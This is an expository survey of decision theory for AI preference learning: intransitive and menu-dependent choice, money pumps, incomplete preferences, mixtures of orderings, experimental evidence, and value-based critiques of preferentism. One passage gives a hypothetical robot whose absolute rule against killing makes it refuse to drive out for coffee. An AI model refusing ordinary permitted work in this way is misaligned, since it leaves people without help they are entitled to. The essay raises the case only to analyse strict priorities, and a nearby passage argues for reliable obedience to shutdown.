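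LaValle and Fishburn (1988), in *Context-Dependent Choice with Nonlinear and Nontransitive Preferences*, argue that preference cycles deserve serious consideration in theories of how people ought to choose, as well as in theories of how they do. *Nontransitive measurable utility for decision under uncertainty* (1989) derives regret theory's formula from a modified version of Leonard Savage's standard axioms for choice under uncertainty. It weakens the axiom that preferences form a ranking and adds a dominance condition. Regret theory is therefore quite close to expected utility theory, and someone who accepts everything but transitivity can still calculate with probabilities and numerical values.

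### Larger menus

A two-place function leaves open what a person does with more than two options. Among the three hotel rooms, each loses to one of the others, so there is no best room to pick. One response is to make the value of an option depend on the whole menu. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a decomposition that goes back to marketing research of the 1980s. It divides the utility of option $j$ on menu $S$ into an intrinsic part $b_j$ and the effects $e_j$ of the other options:

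$$u_j(S) = b_j + \sum_{k} e_j(k) + \sum_{k,\,l} e_j(k,l) + \dots$$

The first sum runs over the other options one at a time, the second over pairs of them, and so on up to all the others together. The person then picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{u_j(S)}$. When all the effects are zero, this is the usual extension of Bradley-Terry to larger menus. With two options, the difference in utility is $b_x - b_y + e_x(y) - e_y(x)$, which changes sign when $x$ and $y$ are swapped. Shafer's function is therefore the two-option case of the decomposition.

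A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than one of its rivals and makes that rival look better. In the decomposition, it appears as a single option's positive effect on the rival's utility. Suppose the traveller's intrinsic utilities are 2 for Cardiff and 1 for Bangkok, so she picks Bangkok 27% of the time. A travel agent then adds a second Bangkok holiday, whose intrinsic utility is −2 because it has the same flights but a worse hotel and a higher price. Without context effects, it would take a few choices from both other options, and the original Bangkok holiday would fall to 26.5%. If the decoy instead adds 1.5 to the original's utility, the original rises to 62%.

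No random utility model can reproduce that rise. In such a model, a person chooses whichever option has the highest utility at that moment. If an option on both menus would be chosen from the larger one, it would also be chosen from the smaller one. Adding an option can therefore never increase another option's share.

Other context effects appear as other terms. If Bangkok gains from being the middle option between two extremes, the effect $e_j(k,l)$ of those two extremes is positive. Near-duplicates have a negative effect on each other, which can solve the earlier problem of the two Cardiff holidays that differ only in the wallpaper. If each lowers the other's utility by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the two together get the same share that one Cardiff holiday would have had.

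However, choices alone cannot show which option a decoy has affected. Adding the same amount to every utility on a menu leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit equally well whether the decoy raises Bangkok's utility by 1.5 or lowers Cardiff's and its own by 1.5. Someone trying to please the traveller might need to know whether she has come to like Bangkok more or Cardiff less.

The full decomposition can also fit any set of choice probabilities, provided none is zero, because $u_j(S)$ can be set to the logarithm of the observed share. With ten options it has 5,120 terms, compared with nine scores for the context-free model. Zhang and colleagues address this with a neural network in which each layer adds effects of one higher order. A modeller can stop at the effects of single options, or of pairs, and this limit is what makes the model testable.

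### Sen's examples

The decoy changes how attractive an option seems, whereas in Amartya Sen's examples the menu changes what taking the option means. A condition that Sen named property α requires that a person who chooses an option from a large menu also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it. This seems harmless, because removing options she did not want should not change her mind. But Erna, a dinner guest who leaves the last apple but takes it when there is also an orange, violates it.

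Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two more of Sen's cases. In one, a person offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only that slice and the smallest, she takes the smallest, because she never takes the largest. In the other, a visitor chooses tea with the host over going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The cake eater is following a rule of politeness whose requirements depend on the menu, while the visitor has learned something about the host from the offer of cocaine.

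The traveller's choices between pairs of hotel rooms form a cycle, but they still fit a function $v(x,y)$. Erna's choices fit no such function, because whether she prefers the apple to nothing depends on whether there is also an orange. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who makes the choice. For example, Erna might be delighted if her host put the last apple on her plate.

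### Redescribing the options

A defender of the single scale can reply that these examples describe the options too crudely. Erna refused to take the last piece of fruit at the first dinner, and agreed to take an apple and leave an orange at the second. If those are different outcomes, one fixed scale can give them different values. Similarly, the cake eater always prefers the second-largest piece, and tea with a host who offers only tea is a different outcome from tea with one who also offers cocaine.

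Baccelli and Mongin object that redescribing the outcomes avoids a violation of property α by making the property inapplicable. Property α concerns removing options from a menu, and under the new descriptions neither menu contains the other.

The same move can remove any cycle. Suppose someone takes A over B, B over C and C over A. We can relabel the outcomes she chose as "A when the alternative was B", "B when the alternative was C" and "C when the alternative was A", and do the same for the ones she rejected. Her three choices now involve six different outcomes, and a utility function that gives 1 to those she chose and 0 to the others fits perfectly. Filipović, in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, credits the philosopher John Broome with pointing out that this threatens to make the requirements of rationality empty. Such relabelling is the philosophical counterpart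 of the decomposition that fits everything, since giving every option a separate label for each menu is the same as letting $u_j(S)$ vary without limit.

Broome's solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. *Money-Pump Arguments* illustrates this kind of limit with a man who prefers staying at home to a trip to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but prefers mountaineering to staying at home because turning down a mountaineering trip would make him a coward. If it is rational to care about cowardice, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice are different outcomes, and his preferences form a ranking from best to worst: home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home as a coward. If his only reason were that he likes home less when the alternative begins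 with an M, the limit would not allow the distinction and his preferences would form a cycle.

The problem with this limit is that somebody has to decide which differences it is rational to care about, while the axioms were supposed to apply whatever people care about. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* replies that the limit is unnecessary, because the theory has always assumed that the description of a decision includes everything relevant to the person making it. That seems a fair defence of the axioms, but it is little use to a learner that has only choices as data. The learner needs a description of the decision before it can test whether someone is consistent, and what that person finds relevant is part of what it has to infer.

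Redescribing outcomes does not always reconcile people's choices with the independence axiom, even when the theorist is free to choose the descriptions. When Baccelli and Mongin add regret or disappointment to the outcomes in Allais's puzzle, they can either keep the axiom or reproduce the choices people make, but not both.

### The money pump

The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump, which cost the stamp collector 30 cents. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, a new professor holds contract A, a full professorship at 5,000 dollars. Contract B is an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars, and contract C is an assistant professorship at 6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because each is more prestigious for only slightly less money, but she prefers C to A because it pays a lot more. Her preferences have the same structure as the traveller's. In a simplified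 version with a single payment, a corrupt dean makes her the same three offers as the stamp dealer: trade A for C, then C for B, then B plus 20 dollars for A. She accepts each one, so she pays 20 dollars for a contract she could have kept for free. According to the argument, this shows that her preferences are irrational.

If the professor knows the dean's plan, she can protect herself by working backwards from the last offer. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with A and a fee to pay. She prefers C to that, so she would refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts the first offer, because it gets her C, which she prefers to A, and she keeps C without paying anything.

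The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz answered this in *Money Pump with Foresight* with a dean who repeats any offer she refuses. But predicting her choices in that case means assuming that she would still choose rationally after having made an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid that assumption by reordering the offers. She starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

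1. The dean offers to let her keep A for a fee of 20 dollars.
2. If she refuses, he offers to exchange A for B.
3. If she refuses again, he offers to exchange A for C.

At the third offer she would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first is then a choice between B and paying 20 dollars to keep A, which she already has. She pays because she looked ahead. If a one-cent difference never changes her preferences, however much she has to pay, a longer series of offers can extract more than a million dollars from her in the same way.

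She could still escape by being resolute, which means planning to refuse every offer and sticking to the plan. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that at the third offer she prefers C to A, so following the plan means acting against her own preference. If adopting the plan has changed that preference, she has escaped by giving up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to show she should do. She might instead say that she values keeping to her plans. This is redescription again, and *Money-Pump Arguments* holds that it is irrational to care about a past plan for its own sake once the reasons for it have lapsed. Someone who values being able to rely on their own decisions will not accept that premise.

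Rabinowicz himself questions whether being open to exploitation proves that a person is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on the principle that rational preferences must not force a person into irrational conduct in any possible situation. It does not claim that such deans are common, or that cyclic preferences usually do harm. Even if the principle is right, it concerns how people ought to choose, so it gives a learner no reason to assume that people's actual preferences are free of cycles.

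Cycles are also a problem for someone who wants to help. Nishimura (2013) points out that a third party could improve the welfare of a person with cyclic preferences for free by taking her through a cycle of swaps. A travel agent could move the traveller from the 100 room to the 110, then to the 120, then back to the 100. Each move would make her better off by her own comparisons, but she would end up where she began. Even an agent who knew her $v$ exactly would have no obvious best room to book.

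One possible answer comes from a theory by the mathematician Peter Fishburn, which compares two lotteries by averaging $v$ over the pairs of prizes they might give. With a finite set of options, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats. For the hotel rooms, that lottery gives the 110 room half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Against the 100 room it scores $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot (-2) = 0$, which is a tie, and it also ties with the other two rooms. But those proportions depend on how strongly she prefers each room to the next, which can't be inferred from the directions of her choices.

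## The view that a person has several orderings, or an incomplete one

A person whose choices waver or go round in circles may still have consistent preferences. She may have several rankings, each of them transitive, that disagree about some options. Take a second traveller, who cares about seeing friends, good weather and a short journey:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
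| Weather | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Journey | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

Her overall preferences depend on how these rankings combine. She might prefer one city to another only when all three rankings agree, and have no preference when they conflict. Or she might use a single ranking each time she chooses, depending on her mood.

### Preferring only what every ranking prefers

A strict partial order is a relation that is transitive and never ranks two options both ways, but may leave some pairs unranked. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, build one from several rankings by keeping only what they agree on. If $u_k(x)$ is the score of option $x$ in ranking $k$, then

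$$x \succ y \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_k(x) > u_k(y) \text{ for every } k.$$

With enough rankings, this rule can produce any partial order on a finite set of options. No city is above another in all three of the traveller's rankings, so the rule gives her no preferences among the three cities. If she stopped caring about friends, Amsterdam would be above Cardiff in both remaining rankings, so the rule would give her a preference for Amsterdam over Cardiff but none between Bangkok and either of them.

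The same idea extends to lotteries. In 1962 the mathematician Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The result is a person with a set $U$ of utility functions instead of one. As Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise it, she ranks lottery $p$ at least as high as $q$ when

$$\mathbb{E}[u(p)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(q)] \quad \text{for all } u \in U.$$

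In a related theory by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one gamble to another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Bewley's theory applies to someone who can't rank two insurance policies because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill, while Aumann's applies to someone who can't rank them because she is unsure how much risk she can tolerate.

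Knowing where a person's utilities agree doesn't determine what she would choose from a menu. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) collects the utilities in a vector and describes two rules. She might be willing to take any option that no other option beats on every utility, or only options that are best on at least one. Suppose she cares about weather and the journey, and Lisbon comes second on both, behind a different city each time. No city beats Lisbon on both, so she might go there under the first rule but never under the second. If there are no ties, the two rules agree on every pair of options, so only her choices from larger menus can show which one she follows.

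### Drawing one ranking at a time

In a mixture, the person has a definite ranking whenever she chooses, but it is not always the same one. If ranking $k$ takes over with probability $\pi_k$, then

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sum_k \pi_k \,\mathbf{1}[u_k(x) > u_k(y)],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose each of the traveller's rankings takes over a third of the time. She then picks Cardiff over Bangkok two times in three, since friends and the journey both favour Cardiff. She also picks Bangkok over Amsterdam, and Amsterdam over Cardiff, two times in three. Her majority choices form a cycle and violate even weak stochastic transitivity, although no ranking she ever used contains a cycle. The cycle doesn't depend on equal weights, and appears whenever each of the three has a weight below one half. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same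 pattern among voters in 1785.

A mixture of orderings and a partial order can both make a person's answers vary, but with a partial order the variation can depend on how the question is asked. In the simplest model that Li and colleagues use, a person asked for a full ranking picks at random among those that respect her partial order. Suppose the traveller's only preference is for Amsterdam over Cardiff. Three full rankings of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff respect it, and Amsterdam is above Bangkok in two of them, so she ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok two-thirds of the time. If she is asked only about Amsterdam and Bangkok, her partial order doesn't constrain her answer, and she picks Amsterdam half the time. A mixture predicts the same share for both questions.

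### Priorities that no amount can outweigh

Several utilities can also have a strict order of importance. With a lexicographic utility, a person compares options on $u_1$ and looks at $u_2$ only to break a tie:

$$x \succ y \quad \text{if } u_1(x) > u_1(y), \text{ or if } u_1(x) = u_1(y) \text{ and } u_2(x) > u_2(y).$$

Lexicographic preferences rank options by one criterion and use the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words letter by letter. They are complete and transitive, but they violate continuity. Suppose somebody puts safety before money. She ranks being safe with 100 euros above being safe without the money, and both above being unsafe. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst of these outcomes to be exactly as good for her as the middle one. No such lottery exists, because any chance of being unsafe makes the lottery worse than the middle outcome,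 and without that chance she is certain to get the best one.

With a fixed, finite list of options, lexicographic preferences are a ranking that ordinary numbers can represent. This can fail when there is no limit on the amount of the lesser good. Benavoli and colleagues consider a robot that should obey an instruction to shut down, whatever work it leaves unfinished. A designer could add a bonus to the utility of obeying, but no finite bonus works for every number of tasks. If each task is worth up to 10, for example, a bonus of 25 outweighs two tasks but not always three. An infinite bonus would give all obedient acts the same utility, however good or bad the robot's work. A lexicographic utility avoids both problems because it compares obedience first and uses the value of the work only to break ties.

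Strict priorities are much harder to follow when the first concern involves risk. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive out for coffee, since every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. Likewise, a person who gave safety strict priority would rarely consider anything else, because almost every choice slightly changes the risk of death.

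### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers including Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang have argued for incomparability from cases like this one. A student has offers to study law and music, and prefers neither. The law school then adds a bursary of 100 euros. She prefers law with the bursary to law without it, but she still doesn't prefer it to music. If she had been indifferent between the original offers, she would now prefer law with the bursary to music. Her preferences are therefore incomplete, because she neither preferred one of the original offers nor was indifferent between them.

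But a single scale with a threshold can produce the same answers. Suppose she notices a difference in utility only if it is greater than 1, and that law is worth 0, music 0.6 and law with the bursary 1.2. She notices that the bursary improves law, but she can't tell either law offer from music. Benavoli and colleagues call this a limit of discernibility and distinguish it from having several utilities. Improving law again can show which explanation is wrong. With a threshold, she must prefer law after a second noticeable improvement, because law is then worth more than 2 and music at most 1. With several utilities, she may remain unable to choose however large the bursary is, because one of them may ignore money. If she still can't choose after two noticeable improvements, a single scale with one threshold doesn't describe her.

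Another reply is that the student has a complete ranking but doesn't know what it is. Perhaps she slightly prefers music, but by more than the bursary is worth to her. If so, the fact that she can't tell which she prefers doesn't show that she prefers neither. John Broome has argued instead that "better than" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is. Some ways of making it precise put law higher, and others put music higher.

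The vagueness reply uses the same mathematics as Aumann's theory, since each utility function in the set can represent one way of making the comparison precise, so it is hard to see how we could tell vagueness from incomparability by her choices. It matters more whether she has a ranking she doesn't yet know. If she does, her hesitant choices are noisy evidence of it, and trying out both subjects should help. Otherwise, a learner that averages her answers will attribute to her a preference she doesn't have. Acting on an incomplete ranking can also leave her worse off, because she might swap law with the bursary for music, and then music for law without the bursary.

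### Experiments that let people decline to choose

A forced choice doesn't show whether a person prefers the option she picks, is indifferent between the options or can't rank them. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, therefore let participants pay a small amount to postpone a choice involving lotteries. An indifferent person has no reason to pay, since either option suits her. Some participants paid, and Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that people with complete preferences might also pay to wait, for instance because they expect to learn something or want to keep their options open.

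*Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2014) compared people who had to choose between real goods with people who could pay a little to defer. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent. We would expect this if forcing people to choose between options they can't rank adds inconsistency. But arbitrary choices between tied options could also look inconsistent, and ties are common. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) gave 138 people 50 menus of consumer goods and let them choose several items from each. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically with more than three ties.

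Nielsen and Rigotti let people report indifference and incompleteness separately. More than 1,300 participants compared gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. They could skip a comparison if they didn't know which gamble they preferred. An algorithm estimated their preferences from the other answers and paid them according to what it predicted they would choose in a new question. This gave them a reason to leave out answers that might make its predictions less accurate.

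In the main sample, 39% of people reported that they could not rank at least one pair. These people did so in only about 7% of their comparisons, and the rate across the whole sample was about 3%. People took longest on the comparisons that they reported they could not rank. Uncertainty about the odds explains little of these reports. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% reported incompleteness, compared with 43% of the rest, and telling people the probability did not change the share who reported it. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, that share rose to 76%.

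The same participants also answered the questions with no option to skip them or report indifference. They violated transitivity far more often in this version, and incompleteness and indifference could explain about a third of the violations. 95% of participants reversed at least one strict preference between the two versions. Nielsen and Rigotti count this as indirect evidence of incompleteness, but ordinary noise can also reverse a choice between two nearly equal gambles. The direct reports are more convincing, and they suggest, as Nielsen and Rigotti also conclude, that forced choices between simple gambles mostly reflect real preferences.

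Halevy and colleagues criticise this design too, because participants may want to randomise but cannot teach the algorithm to randomise for them. In their own experiment, 218 people bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could let chance pick the bet. For each bet, participants also reported how likely a lottery for the same prize would have to be to pay out for them to find it equally good. They could report a range of chances, and for lotteries in that range a coin toss decided whether they got the bet or the lottery.

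The ranges can reveal preferences that no complete ranking would produce. Suppose a woman reports 45% to 55% for both bets. She would rather toss a coin between the left bet and a lottery that wins 54% of the time than take the lottery outright, and the same goes for the right bet. People who like to hedge have convex preferences, which means that if they like two gambles at least as much as a third, they also like a mixture of the two at least as much as the third. She should therefore accept an even mixture of her two coin tosses in place of the lottery. That mixture gives her each bet a quarter of the time and the lottery half the time. Exactly one of the bets wins, so her overall chance is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.54 = 0.52$, and she has accepted a 52% chance of the prize instead of 54%. This argument uses full transitivity. Halevy and colleagues' tests assume less, so they also rule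 out more unusual kinds of complete preference.

Participants let chance pick the bet in 63% of rounds. Indifference could explain 32% of those rounds, and complete preferences with a taste for hedging could explain another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues treat this share as a lower bound on incompleteness. A comparison of two tasks shows how incompleteness differs from indifference. Participants were about equally good at spotting the larger of two squares and the larger of two rectangles. They valued both bets at exactly 50% in half of the rounds with squares, but in only 18% of the rounds with rectangles, which have two side lengths to weigh up rather than one. Ranges became more common, rising from 32% of rounds with squares to 54% with rectangles. However, everyone in the experiment wanted the same prize, so the results show incomplete beliefs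 rather than conflicting tastes.

Evidence about tastes comes from a survey of 2,050 Dutch adults in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off* (Burone and Decancq, 2026). People compared their own lives with alternatives that differed in income, health and social relations, and 26% said at least once that they didn't know which was better. These people also took longer to respond. Burone and Decancq used the answers to estimate the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would be as good as each person's actual life. For people who couldn't rank some alternatives, the estimate was a range of incomes. Of those in the bottom tenth when people were ranked by the lower end of the range, only 42% were still there when people were ranked by the upper end.

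These studies suggest that people are more often unable to rank options when they have more to weigh up. This supports the idea that a person has several rankings, since more considerations are more likely to conflict. But complicated comparisons also make it harder for people to work out what they prefer, and Burone and Decancq take no position on which explanation is right.

### Learning several utilities

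A learner can look for several utilities if it records every option a person is willing to take from a menu. Economists call the rule that links each menu to those options a choice function. Benavoli and colleagues start from a probability distribution over pairs of smooth utility functions and update it on each recorded choice. They tested the method on a simulated person with two hidden utilities. From one menu, she kept both an option with utilities (9.1, 8.88) and one with utilities (9.47, 3.05), because each was better on one of the two. After 100 choices among 60 options, the learner had recovered both functions, up to changes that preserve how each function ranks the options. The test shows that the method can work, but the learner was given the number of utilities, and the simulated person followed exactly the choice rule that the method assumes.

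Benavoli and colleagues also work out what happens if the person must pick one option. Suppose she gives the first utility a weight that varies randomly around $t$, and the second utility the rest. If $x$ is better than $y$ by $\Delta_1$ on the first utility and $\Delta_2$ on the second, then approximately

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1 + (1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2|}\right),$$

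where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ measures how much the weight varies. Take $t = \tfrac12$ and $\tau = 0.1$. If $x$ is better by 1 on both utilities, she always picks it. If it is better by 6 on one and worse by 4 on the other, the average advantage is still 1, but she picks it only 84% of the time. A learner that assumes one utility and constant noise would conclude that she prefers $x$ less strongly in the second case, or that she sometimes makes mistakes.

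These forced choices can form a majority cycle with three utilities, like the second traveller's, but never with two, because the majority then always follows the ranking given by her median weight.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current methods for aligning AI are flawed from the start, because annotators must choose between answers they may be unable to rank. The size of the problem depends on how often annotators are unable to rank the answers. Nielsen and Rigotti's figure of 3% suggests that this is rare for simple gambles, but two long chatbot answers may be more like their complex gambles.

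### Finding mixtures in data

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, look for several orderings in choices between pairs. They first test whether strong stochastic transitivity fails more often than chance would explain. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of choices in which $i$ beats $j$, the shortfall for three items ordered from highest to lowest average win rate is

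$$\max\big(\max(p_{ij},\, p_{jk}) - p_{ik},\; 0\big).$$

For the earlier snack data, with rates of 84%, 58% and 61%, the shortfall is 0.23. Chawla and colleagues average the shortfall over all such triples. They then fit a curve in which a larger gap in average win rate never lowers the probability of winning, simulate 1,000 data sets from it, and check whether the real average shortfall is larger than the simulated ones.

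Most of the study concerns language models. Seven models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, and their shortfalls were too large for the fitted curve in nearly every case. The published test results do not cover human choices.

Chawla and colleagues say this rules out every random utility model, by which they mean only models whose noise is independent and identically distributed across options. Strong stochastic transitivity follows from that assumption and not from random utility in general, as the second traveller shows. Let Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam each have a utility of 0, and let the noise added to them be (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 2) with equal probability. Each city's noise has the same distribution, but the three are not independent, and the result is exactly her cycle. Failing the test therefore counts against a single scale with independent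 noise, but does not show that there are several orderings.

To estimate how many orderings there might be, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models. One set of scores $\theta_k$ takes over with probability $\pi_k$, and then

$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}),$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the chance of deciding by coin toss and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They report the effective number of orderings, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$, which is 3 for three equally common orderings and lower if some are rarer.

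They also fitted this model to human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a driverless car should sacrifice. They found three orderings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, equivalent to 2.57 effective orderings. The most common one protects children and pregnant women, while the second protects doctors, executives and people who cross legally. But these data pool many people's votes, so 2.57 is not an estimate of how many orderings one person has. As with the snack data, groups of people who each keep one fixed ordering could produce the same pattern.

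Mixtures often predicted the language models' choices on unseen pairs better than a single Bradley-Terry model did, even for questions of fact. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices about city populations fitted several orderings, one with Denver near the top and another with Denver near the bottom. Several orderings may therefore reflect confusion about the facts rather than several sets of values.

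### What pairwise choices leave open

Even unlimited data on pairwise choices may not identify a person's mixture of orderings. Suppose one person ranks the cities Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam half the time and in reverse order the other half. Another ranks them Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam half the time and in reverse order the other half. Both pick each city 50% of the time in every pair, as would someone who tossed a coin. But when choosing among all three cities, the first person never picks Bangkok and the second never picks Cardiff.

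Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that when annotators have different preferences, a learner cannot in general identify how those preferences are distributed from pairwise choices, and needs rankings of three or more answers. Chawla and colleagues get around this by assuming that each ordering follows the logistic formula. On data simulated from their own model, they recovered up to three orderings well and five less well, but the simulation doesn't show that real choices follow that formula.

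Rankings of three options are not always enough either. Suppose somebody always ranks A and B above C and D. Half the time her ranking is ABCD, and the other half it is BADC. If her two rankings were instead ABDC and BACD, each half the time, her rankings of any three options would have the same frequencies as before. Only a ranking of all four shows whether she prefers C to D when she prefers A to B.

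Pooling choices from different people loses still more information. If annotators split evenly between two answers, half may firmly prefer each answer, or all of them may be unable to decide and guess. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) argues that no estimator can distinguish these cases if the data contain only anonymous choices between two answers. Asking the same annotators again would help, because those with firm preferences would repeat their answers, while those who guess would repeat theirs only half the time. But someone who draws a new ranking each time could also repeat her answer half the time. To distinguish her from someone who is guessing, the developer has to let annotators say they can't choose.

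## The view that preferences are products of deeper values and reasons

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that people work out what they prefer from other things they care about, and that a ranking or utility function records only the result. On this view, a system that learns preferences needs the reasons behind them as much as the ranking. An annotator who picks one answer over another, or says she can't choose, hasn't told the developer why. Two people can rank the same options in the same order for different reasons, and those reasons determine how each will rank a new option.

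### Values that serve other values

People get to act on only some of the things they care about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) says that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had a chance to show it by running away from one. Suppose $V$ assigns a number to every outcome a person cares about. Her behaviour reveals $V$ for only some of those outcomes, so a learner can match $V$ perfectly on them and still be wrong about the rest. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalisation problem.

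Statistics can fill some of the gaps. Spotify predicts fairly well whether someone will like a band they have never heard, because it has data on many other listeners. But de Font-Reaulx doubts that this works in general. Much of what people care about depends on their personal circumstances, so other people are a poor guide to it, and there are no data on a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe.

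People seem to manage without such data. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin wants no scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since a scorpion would threaten the cousin's health. He infers one value from another, in the same way that a learner infers values from actions. His formula for the value of an outcome $o$ adds its intrinsic value $r(o)$, which it has for its own sake, to its impact on other outcomes $x_i$ that the person values:

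$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact on $x$ is the difference that $o$ makes to what she can expect:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

Here $\neg x$ means that $x$ does not happen, and the probabilities are the person's own beliefs.

In De Font-Reaulx's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and no flu is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 2%. She doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, so its value to her is $(-100 \cdot 0.02) - (-100 \cdot 0.10) = 8$. The vaccine is worth 0 to someone who is already immune, because it doesn't change their risk.

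Reinforcement learning usually values a state by the total reward the agent can expect from then on. On that measure, the vaccinated state is worth −2 to Miriam and 0 to the immune person. It looks better for the immune person, whom the vaccine doesn't help, because the calculation doesn't subtract what each of them could have expected without the vaccine.

If clinics mostly vaccinate people during outbreaks, Miriam might take a visit to a clinic as a sign that she is more likely to get flu. De Font-Reaulx's formula therefore uses the probability of flu if somebody intervened to vaccinate her, leaving her beliefs about the causes of vaccination unchanged.

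Longer chains of values also need a convention to prevent double counting. Suppose flu is bad only because it would certainly make Miriam miss a wedding, and missing it has a value of −100. The formula then values flu at −100, but it also values no flu at +100, because it compares no flu with having flu. As a result, it values vaccination at 16 instead of 8. Setting the value of $\neg x$ to 0 at each step prevents this.

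A colleague of Miriam's is immune to flu and gets vaccinated only for a bonus from their employer, which is worth 8 to him. A utility function gives vaccination the same value for both. But if a pharmacy sells a nasal spray that cuts the risk of flu from 10% to 4%, the formula values the spray at 6 for Miriam and 0 for her colleague. De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning would miss this difference, because it would conclude from Miriam's behaviour that she finds vaccination itself rewarding.

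That criticism is fair if the learner scores vaccination directly. But expected utility theory has always allowed people to value an act only for its likely effects. A learner that included flu among its states, and knew how vaccination changes the risk, could assign the −100 to flu. De Font-Reaulx suggests building on model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a model of what causes what. So his proposal is compatible with utility functions, provided the learner also models the person's beliefs about cause and effect.

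The formula also doesn't specify what people value for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes fast cars, freedom of speech and the survival of the tiger. Even if people value many of these as means to something else, a learner still has to find out which outcomes have intrinsic value. A new technology might also produce outcomes that people love or hate for their own sake.

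De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should act on the value an option has given a person's own beliefs or the value it would have given accurate ones. For example, someone might smoke only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health. Smoking then has a positive value under his own probabilities, but its value may be negative under accurate ones.

### The critique of preferentism

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject a group of assumptions they call preferentism, including the assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. This assumption appears to be widespread. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most of them leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in.

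Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept. It can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it or a considered judgment in its favour, but in each sense it only ranks one option above another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, beauty and health, both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls an answer honest is giving a reason to prefer it.

They propose that people make decisions in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. In one example, a person chooses between a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates each country on freedom and on security. She then tries to commensurate the two values, which means working out how much of one is worth how much of the other. If she succeeds, she has a preference, and if she trades values off consistently across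 many options, a utility function can represent the result. If she fails, she has no preference between the countries, though she may still have to decide where to live.

On this account, a utility function describes people where they have traded off their values, but it may not apply elsewhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to make such trade-offs within a narrow task. They don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit can store the results of earlier decisions.

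The separate evaluations resemble the several rankings of the previous section, but here each comes from a procedure that people can also apply to new options. For example, a person judges whether an action is helpful by working out what someone else is trying to do and then whether the action contributed to it. She judges whether a research paper is novel by comparing it with what others have already published, so the same paper could be novel one year and not the next.

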